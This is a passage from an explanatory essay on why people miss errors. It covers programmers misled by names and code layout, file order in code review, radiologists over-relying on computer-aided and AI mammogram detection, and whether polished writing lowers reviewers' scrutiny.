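Filling in a missing line is different from checking one that is there. Another of Hansen and colleagues' programs calculated the product and the sum of some numbers. One version swapped the usual starting values, so the product started at 0 and the sum at 1. The researchers expected experienced programmers to make more errors on this version because it looked like a standard calculation. They didn't, and average scores were higher than on the normal version, probably because multiplying by zero is easier than working out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. So a broken convention doesn't always mislead people, at least when they have to work through the program step by step.

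The layout of code creates expectations too. In a third program, a loop printed two messages each time it ran. When two blank lines separated the instructions for the messages, 59 per cent of the answers treated the second message as if it were printed after the loop. Without the blank lines, 15 per cent did. Python ignores blank lines, but programmers often use them to separate blocks of code. More experienced people were not significantly less likely to make this mistake.

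### Names that mislead

Programmers also use names to guess what code does. One of Hansen and colleagues' programs started with the number 4 and applied functions called "add_1" and "twice" to it, two times each. The functions did their arithmetic but never returned the result, so the number stayed at 4. About half the participants got this wrong, typically answering 22, which would have been correct if the functions had done what their names implied. People with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22, which suggests that some of the errors came from not knowing how Python handles numbers inside functions.

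Good names help people find bugs. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers looked for a defect in code that was syntactically correct but did the wrong thing, and they found it about 14 per cent faster when the names were descriptive. Names made no such difference when they looked for a syntax error, which they could find without understanding the code. The style of the names affected how well more experienced developers understood the code, but not how well less experienced ones did. If experienced developers rely more on names, a wrong name may mislead them more.

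Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, found misleading names in code that companies were already using. They gave nine professional developers six pieces of code, with either the original variable names or single letters. The original names helped with three pieces. They made no significant difference for the other three, which the researchers attributed to poor and even misleading names. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes these names as worse than meaningless letters, and adds that the original programmers presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone. Because only nine developers took part, the experiment is better evidence that such names exist than of how much harm they do.

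A larger experiment found little harm from misleading names. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They were right 40.5 per cent of the time with the original variable names, 38.7 per cent with meaningless names and 38.0 per cent with misleading ones. With only about 120 answers for each version, these differences could be due to chance, but misleading names could also lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

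The researchers took the misleading names at random from other programs, so one function that calculated a number sequence was called "smoothArea". Students could probably tell that such a name had nothing to do with the code. They also spent about a minute longer on the altered code than on the originals, which suggests that they stopped relying on names and worked through the steps. A name that is nearly right would give them less reason to slow down, just as people accept Moses but not Nixon in the question about the ark.

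### Sticking with a first idea

Few studies have directly tested the Einstellung effect in programmers. A convincing test has to show that people find the better solution when the familiar one is unavailable, as Bilalić and colleagues showed with chess players.

The closest attempt is *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* by Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), who asked 129 Python developers to write a short program and tick the Python functions they knew. Fifty-seven of them (44 per cent) used a less efficient method even though they had ticked the function that Python style guides recommend. Some wrote a loop to add up a list instead of using Python's built-in function for sums. As in the chess experiments, the more experienced people were less affected. The 57 developers averaged 25 months of Python experience, and the rest averaged 37.

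Thirty-nine of the 57 went on to solve two sets of four similar tasks, with instructions to write the most efficient code they could. Between the sets, the researchers changed the colours of the editing window for some developers, and also told some of them to forget the earlier tasks. Only two people switched to a recommended method, and both were in the group that had continued without any change.

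The developers clearly had habits, but the experiment doesn't show that these habits stopped them from thinking of anything better. Someone can recognise the name of a function without knowing that it is faster. One participant thought of a shorter solution but felt that it would make errors harder to find. The researchers also chose to study coding style because poorly styled code still works, so the results are weak evidence of how programmers miss bugs.

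Fixation could do more damage in debugging. A programmer who suspects the wrong part of the program may keep searching there, as the chess players kept looking at the squares of the familiar checkmate. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) provides indirect evidence. Programmers who received a list of possible explanations for a fault were about six times as likely to fix it as the other participants. Receiving the list predicted success better than years of experience did, though it didn't make people significantly faster.

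This suggests that many programmers failed because they hadn't thought of the right explanation, but it doesn't suggest that a wrong one had misled them. The list may have helped simply by giving them information they lacked. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), so the true benefit could be much smaller than a factor of six. A direct test would give some programmers a plausible but wrong explanation, give others none, and count how many in each group found the real cause.

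### Comments and file order in code review

Experiments on code review have tested more directly how reviewers' attention affects which bugs they find. In many companies, a colleague reads each change to a program before it goes into use, and can often see other reviewers' earlier comments. A comment about one bug might lead the next reviewer to look only for similar bugs.

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or reminders*, tested this with 85 developers. An existing comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally consider made them more likely to find another bug of that kind, but a comment about a kind they usually check for made no difference. In both cases, they were about as likely as other reviewers to find bugs of a different kind. The researchers had expected the comment to make them overlook those bugs, because a separate psychological test suggested that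 about 70 per cent of the developers were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind.

The comment seems to have worked as a reminder, much like the instruction to focus on security in Braz and Aeberhard's experiment. But with only 85 developers, Spadini and colleagues could have missed a small drop in how often the developers found other bugs.

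The order of the files also matters. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held even when they allowed for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. But as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out, the amount of review activity does not measure how well the review works.

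Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five files of similar length. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 a 10 per cent discount. According to the documentation, levels 2 to 4 qualified, but the code checked for levels above 2. The other bug doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. The UK's entry in a list of shipping costs by country lacked the "break" instruction that should have ended it, so the program went on to the step that doubled the cost for countries not on the list.

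| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Reviewers found both bugs more often in the first file, but the effect of position was statistically significant only for the discount bug. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that position matters for only one kind of bug.

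Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed bugs in the last file because they searched it less. The cause could be tiredness or an overloaded memory rather than what they expected to find. Most didn't notice the effect when asked whether a bug's position had influenced them; 73 per cent said no for the discount bug and 76 per cent for the missing "break".

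There was no sign of satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after finding one bug. Half of the reviewers who found the discount bug also found the missing "break", compared with 44 per cent of those who missed the discount bug. But skilled reviewers tend to find both bugs, which could have hidden a small effect.

Years of professional development, Java experience and code review experience did not predict who would find either bug. People who had reviewed code more often in the previous three months were less likely to find the missing "break", but the researchers tested so many characteristics that one such result could easily arise by chance.

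### What compilers and tests can catch

Programmers have tools that proofreaders and radiologists lack. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, so nobody has to spot a missing bracket by eye. But a compiler would accept both of Fregnan and colleagues' bugs, which are valid Java, and the averaging program with its count starting at 0.

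A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so it can catch an error that every reader has overlooked. If someone runs the averaging program on 4, 6 and 99999 and gets 3.33 instead of 5, they know the program has a bug, however natural "count = 0" looked.

But someone still has to choose the inputs. To test the discount code, a programmer might try levels 1, 3 and 5, one from each band of customers, and would get the right discount every time. The bug appears only at level 2, so to find it the programmer has to suspect a problem at the edge of the band. Someone who misunderstood a rule is also likely to repeat the misunderstanding when writing the tests.

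Compilers and ordinary tests don't catch a missing requirement. Suppose the shop also wanted to refuse discounts to customers whose membership had expired, but nobody wrote this down. The code would compile, match its documentation and pass every test based on that documentation. A reviewer would find no faulty line, however carefully she read. To catch the omission, she would have to ask what the shop needs and notice that a rule is missing, which she has little reason to do if she expects the documentation to be complete.

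## How a silent detection aid leads mammogram readers to miss cancers

In 1998, US regulators approved software that checks mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer, roughly as a programmer's tests check code for errors. The software misses some cancers, and several experiments suggest that people are more likely to miss those cancers when they use it.

Radiologists call such software computer-aided detection (CAD). In the early studies, the reader examined the film as usual, looked at a copy on which the software had marked suspicious areas, and then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software only marked areas, and the reader had to judge whether they looked like cancer. CAD gave a false-negative prompt when it failed to mark a cancer, either because it left the whole mammogram unmarked or because it marked only harmless areas.

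Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, link the resulting errors to automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to automated advice or to its absence. Researchers first used the term for pilots in simulated flights. Some pilots acted on false alarms, while others failed to act because the system had raised no alarm. In a later experiment, students did a similar monitoring task with an automated aid and ordinary instruments. The researchers told them that the instruments were completely reliable and the aid was not, but many students still followed the aid when the two disagreed. Mammogram readers have a harder task because they can check the software only against the image.

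### Why no mark comes to mean no cancer

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) marked so many harmless spots that readers learned more from the absence of marks than from the marks themselves. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed a British trial of the program R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers had examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. The counts in the group's papers imply that a case with at least one mark had about a 36 per cent chance of being cancer, hardly more than the 33 per cent for the whole set. For a case with no marks, the chance was roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

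Readers seem to take the lack of a CAD mark as a sign that a woman is healthy. When CAD left a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked, readers wrongly recalled her 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent when they read the same mammograms without CAD. Researchers who watched readers at work also saw some of them treat the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. The software's label carried a warning against this, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that such a warning can help only readers who realise they are doing it.

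Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance silence should give:

odds of cancer after silence = odds before × (share of cancers left unmarked ÷ share of healthy cases left unmarked)

Imaging Technology News (2025) reports how accurately one modern AI system rated mammograms from ordinary screening. Counting only its "elevated risk" ratings as positive, the system flagged 74.4 per cent of cancers and left 86.3 per cent of healthy women unflagged. If 10,000 women attended screening and 40 of them had cancer, it would leave about 10 women with cancer and 8,600 healthy women unflagged. A woman's chance of having cancer would therefore fall from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 850 if the system didn't flag her.

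The absence of a flag is stronger evidence against cancer when the system flags mammograms more readily. If intermediate ratings also count as positive, the system flagged 94 per cent of cancers. It still rated 58.2 per cent of mammograms as low risk, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). With these figures, the chance of cancer when the system raises no flag is about 1 in 2,400.

So it is partly rational to rely on the system's silence, but that silence shouldn't override a suspicion the reader already has. Suppose a reader sees a shadow and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is cancer. If the system then fails to flag it at the stricter setting, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 23 per cent. That is still high enough to justify a recall, because the radiologists in the same study recalled 7.2 per cent of women, and their accuracy figures imply that fewer than one in ten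 of those women had cancer.

The 23 per cent is probably also too low, because the calculation assumes that software and readers err independently. In the British trial, they tended to miss the same cancers. Readers working without CAD failed to recall a woman with cancer 741 times, and CAD had missed the cancer too in 427 of those readings (58 per cent). When readers did recall a woman with cancer, CAD had missed it only about 14 per cent of the time. CAD's silence is therefore least informative about cancers that are hard to see, where readers most want help.

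### What readers did when the software missed a cancer

The British trial included few cancers that CAD had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set with many more for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Of its 60 cases, 30 were cancers. CAD had marked 10 of these correctly, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with CAD. Nobody told them that CAD would miss two-thirds of the cancers this time, compared with about a third or less before.

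These readers recalled only 52 per cent of the women with cancer. The researchers hadn't planned a comparison group, but the result was so low that they asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| | Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
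| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy women, mammogram marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, mammogram unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference was for the unmarked cancers. Of these nine cancers, seven were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD, and two were missed by all 20.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many healthy cases CAD left unmarked, which affects how misleading the absence of marks was. The text puts CAD's specificity at 27 per cent, but the table of cases shows 18 of the 30 healthy cases without marks, which is 60 per cent. The table is more plausible, because the researchers say this set had many more unmarked cases than the earlier ones. Cancer was present in 50 per cent of all cases in the set and, by the table's figure, in 33 per cent of the unmarked ones. If specificity was 27 per cent,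 the absence of marks would have been no use to readers. With either figure, readers who judged unmarked cases by the earlier trial would have been too reassured.

Only 10 of the 20 readers replied to a questionnaire, and many of those hadn't noticed the change. Four thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful this time because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

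Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers showed six experienced readers where each cancer was and asked how hard it was to detect. From the answers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, readers recalled 61 per cent of women with cancer when they used CAD and 73 per cent when they did not. For unmarked cancers, the figures were 33 and 54 per cent, and for wrongly marked ones, 55 and 67 per cent. All three differences were still statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers remained, so the result may not apply to other cancers that CAD fails to mark.

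The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers could not assign readers to them at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers without CAD also did nine percentage points better on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, even though CAD should have helped the other group find those. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but if the readers without CAD were nine points better on every cancer to begin with, CAD's silence would explain only about 12 points of the 21-point gap on visible cancers it left unmarked.

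It is also unclear whether the lack of CAD marks made readers search less or dismiss things they had seen. Excluding the six cancers that were probably invisible, the group averages for unmarked cases give a cut-off (c) of 1.0 with CAD and 0.5 without, and an ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (d′) of 1.1 with CAD and 1.3 without. So the readers with CAD mainly seem to have wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. That fits the idea that they saw something ambiguous and took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) consider it plausible that readers also paid less attention to unmarked cases, but say they found no evidence of it.

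Alberdi and colleagues suggest another possibility, which wouldn't require readers to change their minds. Readers who know the marks are coming may be less inclined to recall a borderline case on their first look. They may wait for a mark to decide it, then not recall the case when none appears.

Other CAD experiments avoid the problem of comparing different readers. In one that Alberdi and colleagues review, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that it marked but fewer of those it left unmarked. In another, seven radiologists read the same images with different sets of marks. When the software missed more cancers and marked more harmless areas, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas. Together with the 2004 study, these results make it fairly likely that CAD's failure to mark a cancer can cause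 readers to miss it.

### Stronger readers may lose most

The British trial found no significant effect of CAD on average. Readers missed 24.7 per cent of cancers without it and 24.2 per cent with it. If they had acted on every correct mark and ignored all of CAD's errors, they would have missed only about 14 per cent.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Among the cancers that CAD marked correctly, readers changed 147 decisions from wrong to right and 113 from right to wrong. Among those it missed, they changed 73 from wrong to right and 89 from right to wrong. Many of these changes must be random, since readers often change their minds when they see a case again. But chance alone would rarely make the balance differ this much between the cancers CAD marked and those it missed (p = 0.027).

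CAD also seemed to help readers with cancers that most of them could find anyway and to hinder them with the hardest ones. In the group's analysis, the less sensitive readers gained most on the easier cancers, while the most sensitive lost most on the difficult ones. This is because less sensitive readers would miss a difficult cancer with or without CAD, so the software's misses mainly affect more sensitive readers, who might have found the cancer on their own.

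This analysis was exploratory, and part of the difference between readers could be a statistical artefact. The researchers ranked readers by how well they had done without CAD. Some of the best will have been lucky and some of the worst unlucky, so the two groups would tend to move closer together on a second reading even if CAD had no effect. This objection doesn't apply to the cancers, because luck would make the easiest ones look harder the second time and the hardest look easier, and the researchers found the opposite.

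The group later went through 5,839 of the trial's written reports to see which spots readers had marked. When readers used CAD, they were less likely to notice a cancer that CAD hadn't marked, or to judge it malignant. In about 13.5 per cent of correct recalls, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot. The most effective 10 to 20 per cent of readers again seemed to do worse with CAD on moderately difficult cancers, even ones that it had marked correctly. Misplaced trust in CAD's silence can't explain the worse results on marked cancers, but readers may have had so many false marks to dismiss that they dismissed some true ones as well.

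Alberdi and colleagues cite a similar finding for text. In an experiment on spelling and grammar checkers, the software's failure to flag errors hurt the performance of people with strong verbal skills more than that of people with weaker ones. Skilled proofreaders, like skilled mammogram readers, would have caught more of those errors on their own.

### Whether readers look less when the AI is silent

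Modern AI systems make fewer false marks than early CAD, but readers still miss cancers that the AI misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The cases comprised 14 cancers that the AI had missed, 26 cancers it had marked correctly, 14 healthy cases with false marks and six healthy cases without marks.

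For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent (10 cancers) to 39 per cent (five or six). The readers were the same people both times, so differences between groups can't explain the drop.

The order of the readings might explain some of the missed cancers, because every reader used the AI second. With the AI, readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, although one might expect false marks to cause more recalls. Median specificity for those cases rose from 21 to 39 per cent. If readers were more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, the AI's silence would be responsible for only part of the missed cancers. The results for the 26 correctly marked cancers would help to settle this, since a general reluctance should have reduced detection there too.

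But false marks may also have reassured readers. The system showed marks with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which it displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may have taken a low score to mean that the system had analyzed the same spot and found little reason for suspicion.

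Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. In the cancer cases that the AI had missed, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers take this as a sign that readers searched less and so missed cancers. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and writes that the data explained the mechanism.

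Fixations fell by about 6 per cent, which looks too small to explain the 45 per cent fall in detection. A proportional fall would have taken detection from 71 to about 66 per cent. Over a 25-second reading, the drop amounts to less than one fixation. Losing one could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but we can't tell from an average rate where the missing fixations would have landed. The rate also leaves out much of what the eyes did. The recorded fixations lasted about half a second each, so at 0.47 per second they would fill only about a quarter of the reading time.

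Accounts of the study disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. According to the study's abstract, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in healthy cases with false marks, and Hall quotes the paper to the same effect. AuntMinnie gives the same figures for cancers the AI missed, which appears to be a mistake. If so, fixations shortened in the cases where readers' decisions improved, which is further reason to doubt that shorter looks caused the missed cancers.

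Another eye-tracking experiment found that readers can be more accurate while searching less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half showing cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5 per cent of the breast instead of 11.1 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4, and their accuracy improved. Searching fell by more than Taib and colleagues found, but here the AI usually directed the readers to the right place.

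So the readers in Taib and colleagues' study probably missed most of the extra cancers because they judged them differently. In Kundel and colleagues' terms, these misses would be recognition or decision errors. To confirm that, researchers would have to report whether readers looked at each missed cancer and for how long.

### When the AI gives the wrong answer

Some systems mark suspicious areas and also suggest how suspicious the whole mammogram is, using the standard BI-RADS categories. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

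| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, and right advice may have raised scores. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated and its error rate was high.

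AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI suggestions, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly changed 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category, so that they were wrong but plausible.

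In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, and they followed the wrong advice 36.1 per cent of the time. In the other half, they answered first but still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9 per cent of those cases. They had already judged these mammograms correctly, so ignorance can't explain the errors.

When the suggestions came with heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent.

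| | Wrong advice followed when it came first | Correct answer changed when advice came second |
|---|---|---|
| All six, AI suggestions only | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Least experienced, AI suggestions only | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced, AI suggestions only | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six, with heatmaps | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Each experience group had only two radiologists, so the differences between groups could come from the individuals rather than their experience. Even with heatmaps, the two most experienced radiologists were wrong on about one in six altered cases.

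The heatmaps always came last, which makes their benefit hard to judge. By then the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and had read 200 cases with an AI that was often wrong, so they might have become more sceptical even without heatmaps. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The raw figures imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 62 per cent, but the researchers' adjusted estimate was 44 per cent.

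*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a larger study, found little benefit from explanations. Its 92 radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Encouraging them to feel more positive or negative about AI also made little difference. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. His experiment is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps protect readers.

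Readers don't always trust AI too much, however. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists' second opinions on mammograms that either an AI or another person had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. But the AI had wrongly flagged more healthy women, so final decisions were less accurate overall, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent after a human first reading. Radiologists may find it easier to reject a false alarm than to question an AI that has found nothing, because a false alarm gives them a particular spot to examine.

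### How AI can mislead readers and still improve screening

The best evidence on real screening favours AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

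Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. AI also reduced radiologists' readings by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These include cancers that the readers missed, so the rate should rise if AI makes readers careless. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. AI is therefore unlikely to raise the rate much, but it may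 not lower it.

The smaller experiment with 12 radiologists gives more limited support. Their accuracy improved with AI, but RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports no clear change in their average sensitivity or specificity. With AI, they more often rated cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases, which raised their measured accuracy without clearly changing their decisions about which women to recall. Jessie Gommers, a joint first author of this study and the MASAI paper, said that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases. The same reassurance is dangerous when the AI has missed a cancer.

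These benefits don't contradict the experiments on AI errors, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong:

change in detection = (share of cancers marked × gain on those) − (share missed × loss on those)

In the British trial, CAD correctly marked about 75 per cent of the cancers, and readers found 1.6 percentage points more of these with CAD than without it. They found 2.3 points fewer of the 25 per cent that it missed. Across all cancers, this was a gain of 1.2 points and a loss of 0.6 points, leaving a net gain of about 0.6 points.

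If readers' detection rate for the cancers the AI misses fell by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study, their detection rate for the other cancers would have to rise to compensate. The next table shows by how much.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Loss in overall detection | Gain needed on the cancers it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 26% | 8 points | 11 points |
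| 35% (Taib and colleagues' test set) | 11 points | 17 points |
| 67% (Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 test set) | 21 points | 64 points |

The first two rows use the miss rates of the modern AI system at its two settings. If the system misses only 6 per cent of cancers, even a large drop in readers' detection of those cancers has little effect on the total. The experiments on AI errors look alarming partly because researchers filled their test sets with cases that the software got wrong. They measure how readers respond to an error, while a trial like MASAI also reflects how rarely errors occur.

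The 32-point figure may overstate the loss in ordinary screening, because readers always used the AI second. It could also understate the loss, because cancers are much rarer in ordinary screening than in a test set, which already makes readers more likely to miss them. Readers who have worked with an accurate AI for years may also be more likely than first-time users to trust it when it marks nothing.

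In MASAI, the AI marked mammograms and also sent those it rated high-risk to two radiologists, so some of the improvement may have come from giving those cases more human attention. The trial can't show whether the marks alone would have helped, or whether radiologists overlooked cancers because the AI hadn't marked them.

The reader's skill also affects the balance. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the general radiologists detected cancer at about the same rate as the specialists. The general radiologists were experienced, with a median of 19 years compared with 11 for the specialists, but they had less specialised skill and more to gain. This fits the British trial's finding that CAD helped weaker readers most.

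Alberdi and colleagues warn that CAD may shift risk from one group of patients to another, so screening can get worse for some women even when it improves overall. Radiologists are more likely to find a cancer that CAD marks. A woman whose cancer it misses might have been better off with a radiologist working alone, but no woman can know in advance whether CAD will mark her cancer.

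## Whether surface polish lowers error detection

Surface polish means correct grammar, tidy formatting and professional wording, whether or not the content is right. A document without typos may reassure reviewers, much as mammogram readers are reassured when software leaves an image unmarked. Writers once needed time and skill to polish a draft, but AI can now polish any draft in seconds.

The evidence that polish makes reviewers miss errors is suggestive but thin. The most direct test comes from a software company that has published few of its figures. The best-known laboratory support came from experiments with hard-to-read fonts, but the effect largely disappeared when researchers tested more people.

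### Why polish might hide errors, or expose them

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reviews evidence that people treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true. People were more likely to believe that Osorno is a city in Chile when the print colour made the sentence easy to read, and they accepted "woes unite foes" more readily than a version that didn't rhyme. Song and Schwarz suggest that easy text feels familiar, and that people trust familiar claims because they assume others believe them too. If so, people may also examine easy text less closely.

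Polish may also suggest that somebody has finished and checked the work, which used to be a fairly sensible assumption. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes research led by Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley. In scientific papers written without AI, poor writing tended to go with poorer research. In papers written with AI, the relationship reversed, and polished, complex writing often accompanied work that journals did not accept. Reviewers who learned to trust good prose may still do so even though it is no longer a reliable sign of good research.

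A third possibility is that typos put reviewers on their guard, so removing them takes away a warning. Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more false statements when false statements were common. A draft full of typos might also make a reviewer expect other errors. But when Becker and colleagues showed students one target letter more often, the students got better at finding that letter and no others. If reviewers respond the same way, typos will mainly make them look for more typos.

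Typos could even make deeper flaws harder to notice. A reviewer who spends most of her time correcting spelling has less of it left for the argument. Because proofreaders adjust their reading to the errors they expect, she may also stop checking whether the conclusions follow. If so, polishing a draft would help reviewers find the deeper flaws.

These explanations also predict different reviewing speeds. If polish hides errors by making a text easy to read, reviewers should finish a polished draft faster.

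### Hard-to-read fonts

Song and Schwarz tested whether people miss more errors in text that is easy to read. They gave 32 students two questions, either in plain black Arial or in a grey font that looked like handwriting. One was the misleading question about how many animals Moses took on the ark. The other was a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The instructions warned students that some questions might be faulty and told them to answer "can't say" to those. In a second experiment, 60 other students answered the sound question and a misleading one about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible. (The man in the story is Jonah.)

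| | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question: gave the expected wrong answer | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses question: answered "can't say" | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Sound question, first experiment: correct | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Joshua question: gave the expected wrong answer | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua question: answered "can't say" | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
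| Sound question, second experiment: correct | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Students were less likely to fall for the misleading questions in the hard font, but they also did worse on the sound question. Across both experiments, they gave the right response to 45 per cent of the questions in the easy font and 46 per cent in the hard one. Song and Schwarz conclude that a hard font makes people doubt the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. Most statements in a typical draft are right, so this sort of doubt could lead a reviewer to wrongly reject many of them.

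The numbers are also small. An exact test on the published counts gives p = 0.049 for the drop in wrong answers to the Moses question, so the result could have been non-significant if one student had answered differently.

Larger experiments have cast doubt on related font effects. In 2007, another team gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and students had to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Students solved an average of 2.45 puzzles in a hard-to-read font and 1.90 in a normal one.

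*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this result with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.42 puzzles in the hard-to-read font and 1.43 in the normal one. The original difference had come almost entirely from one puzzle, which only four of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. About half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, so those 20 students probably did unusually badly on it by chance.

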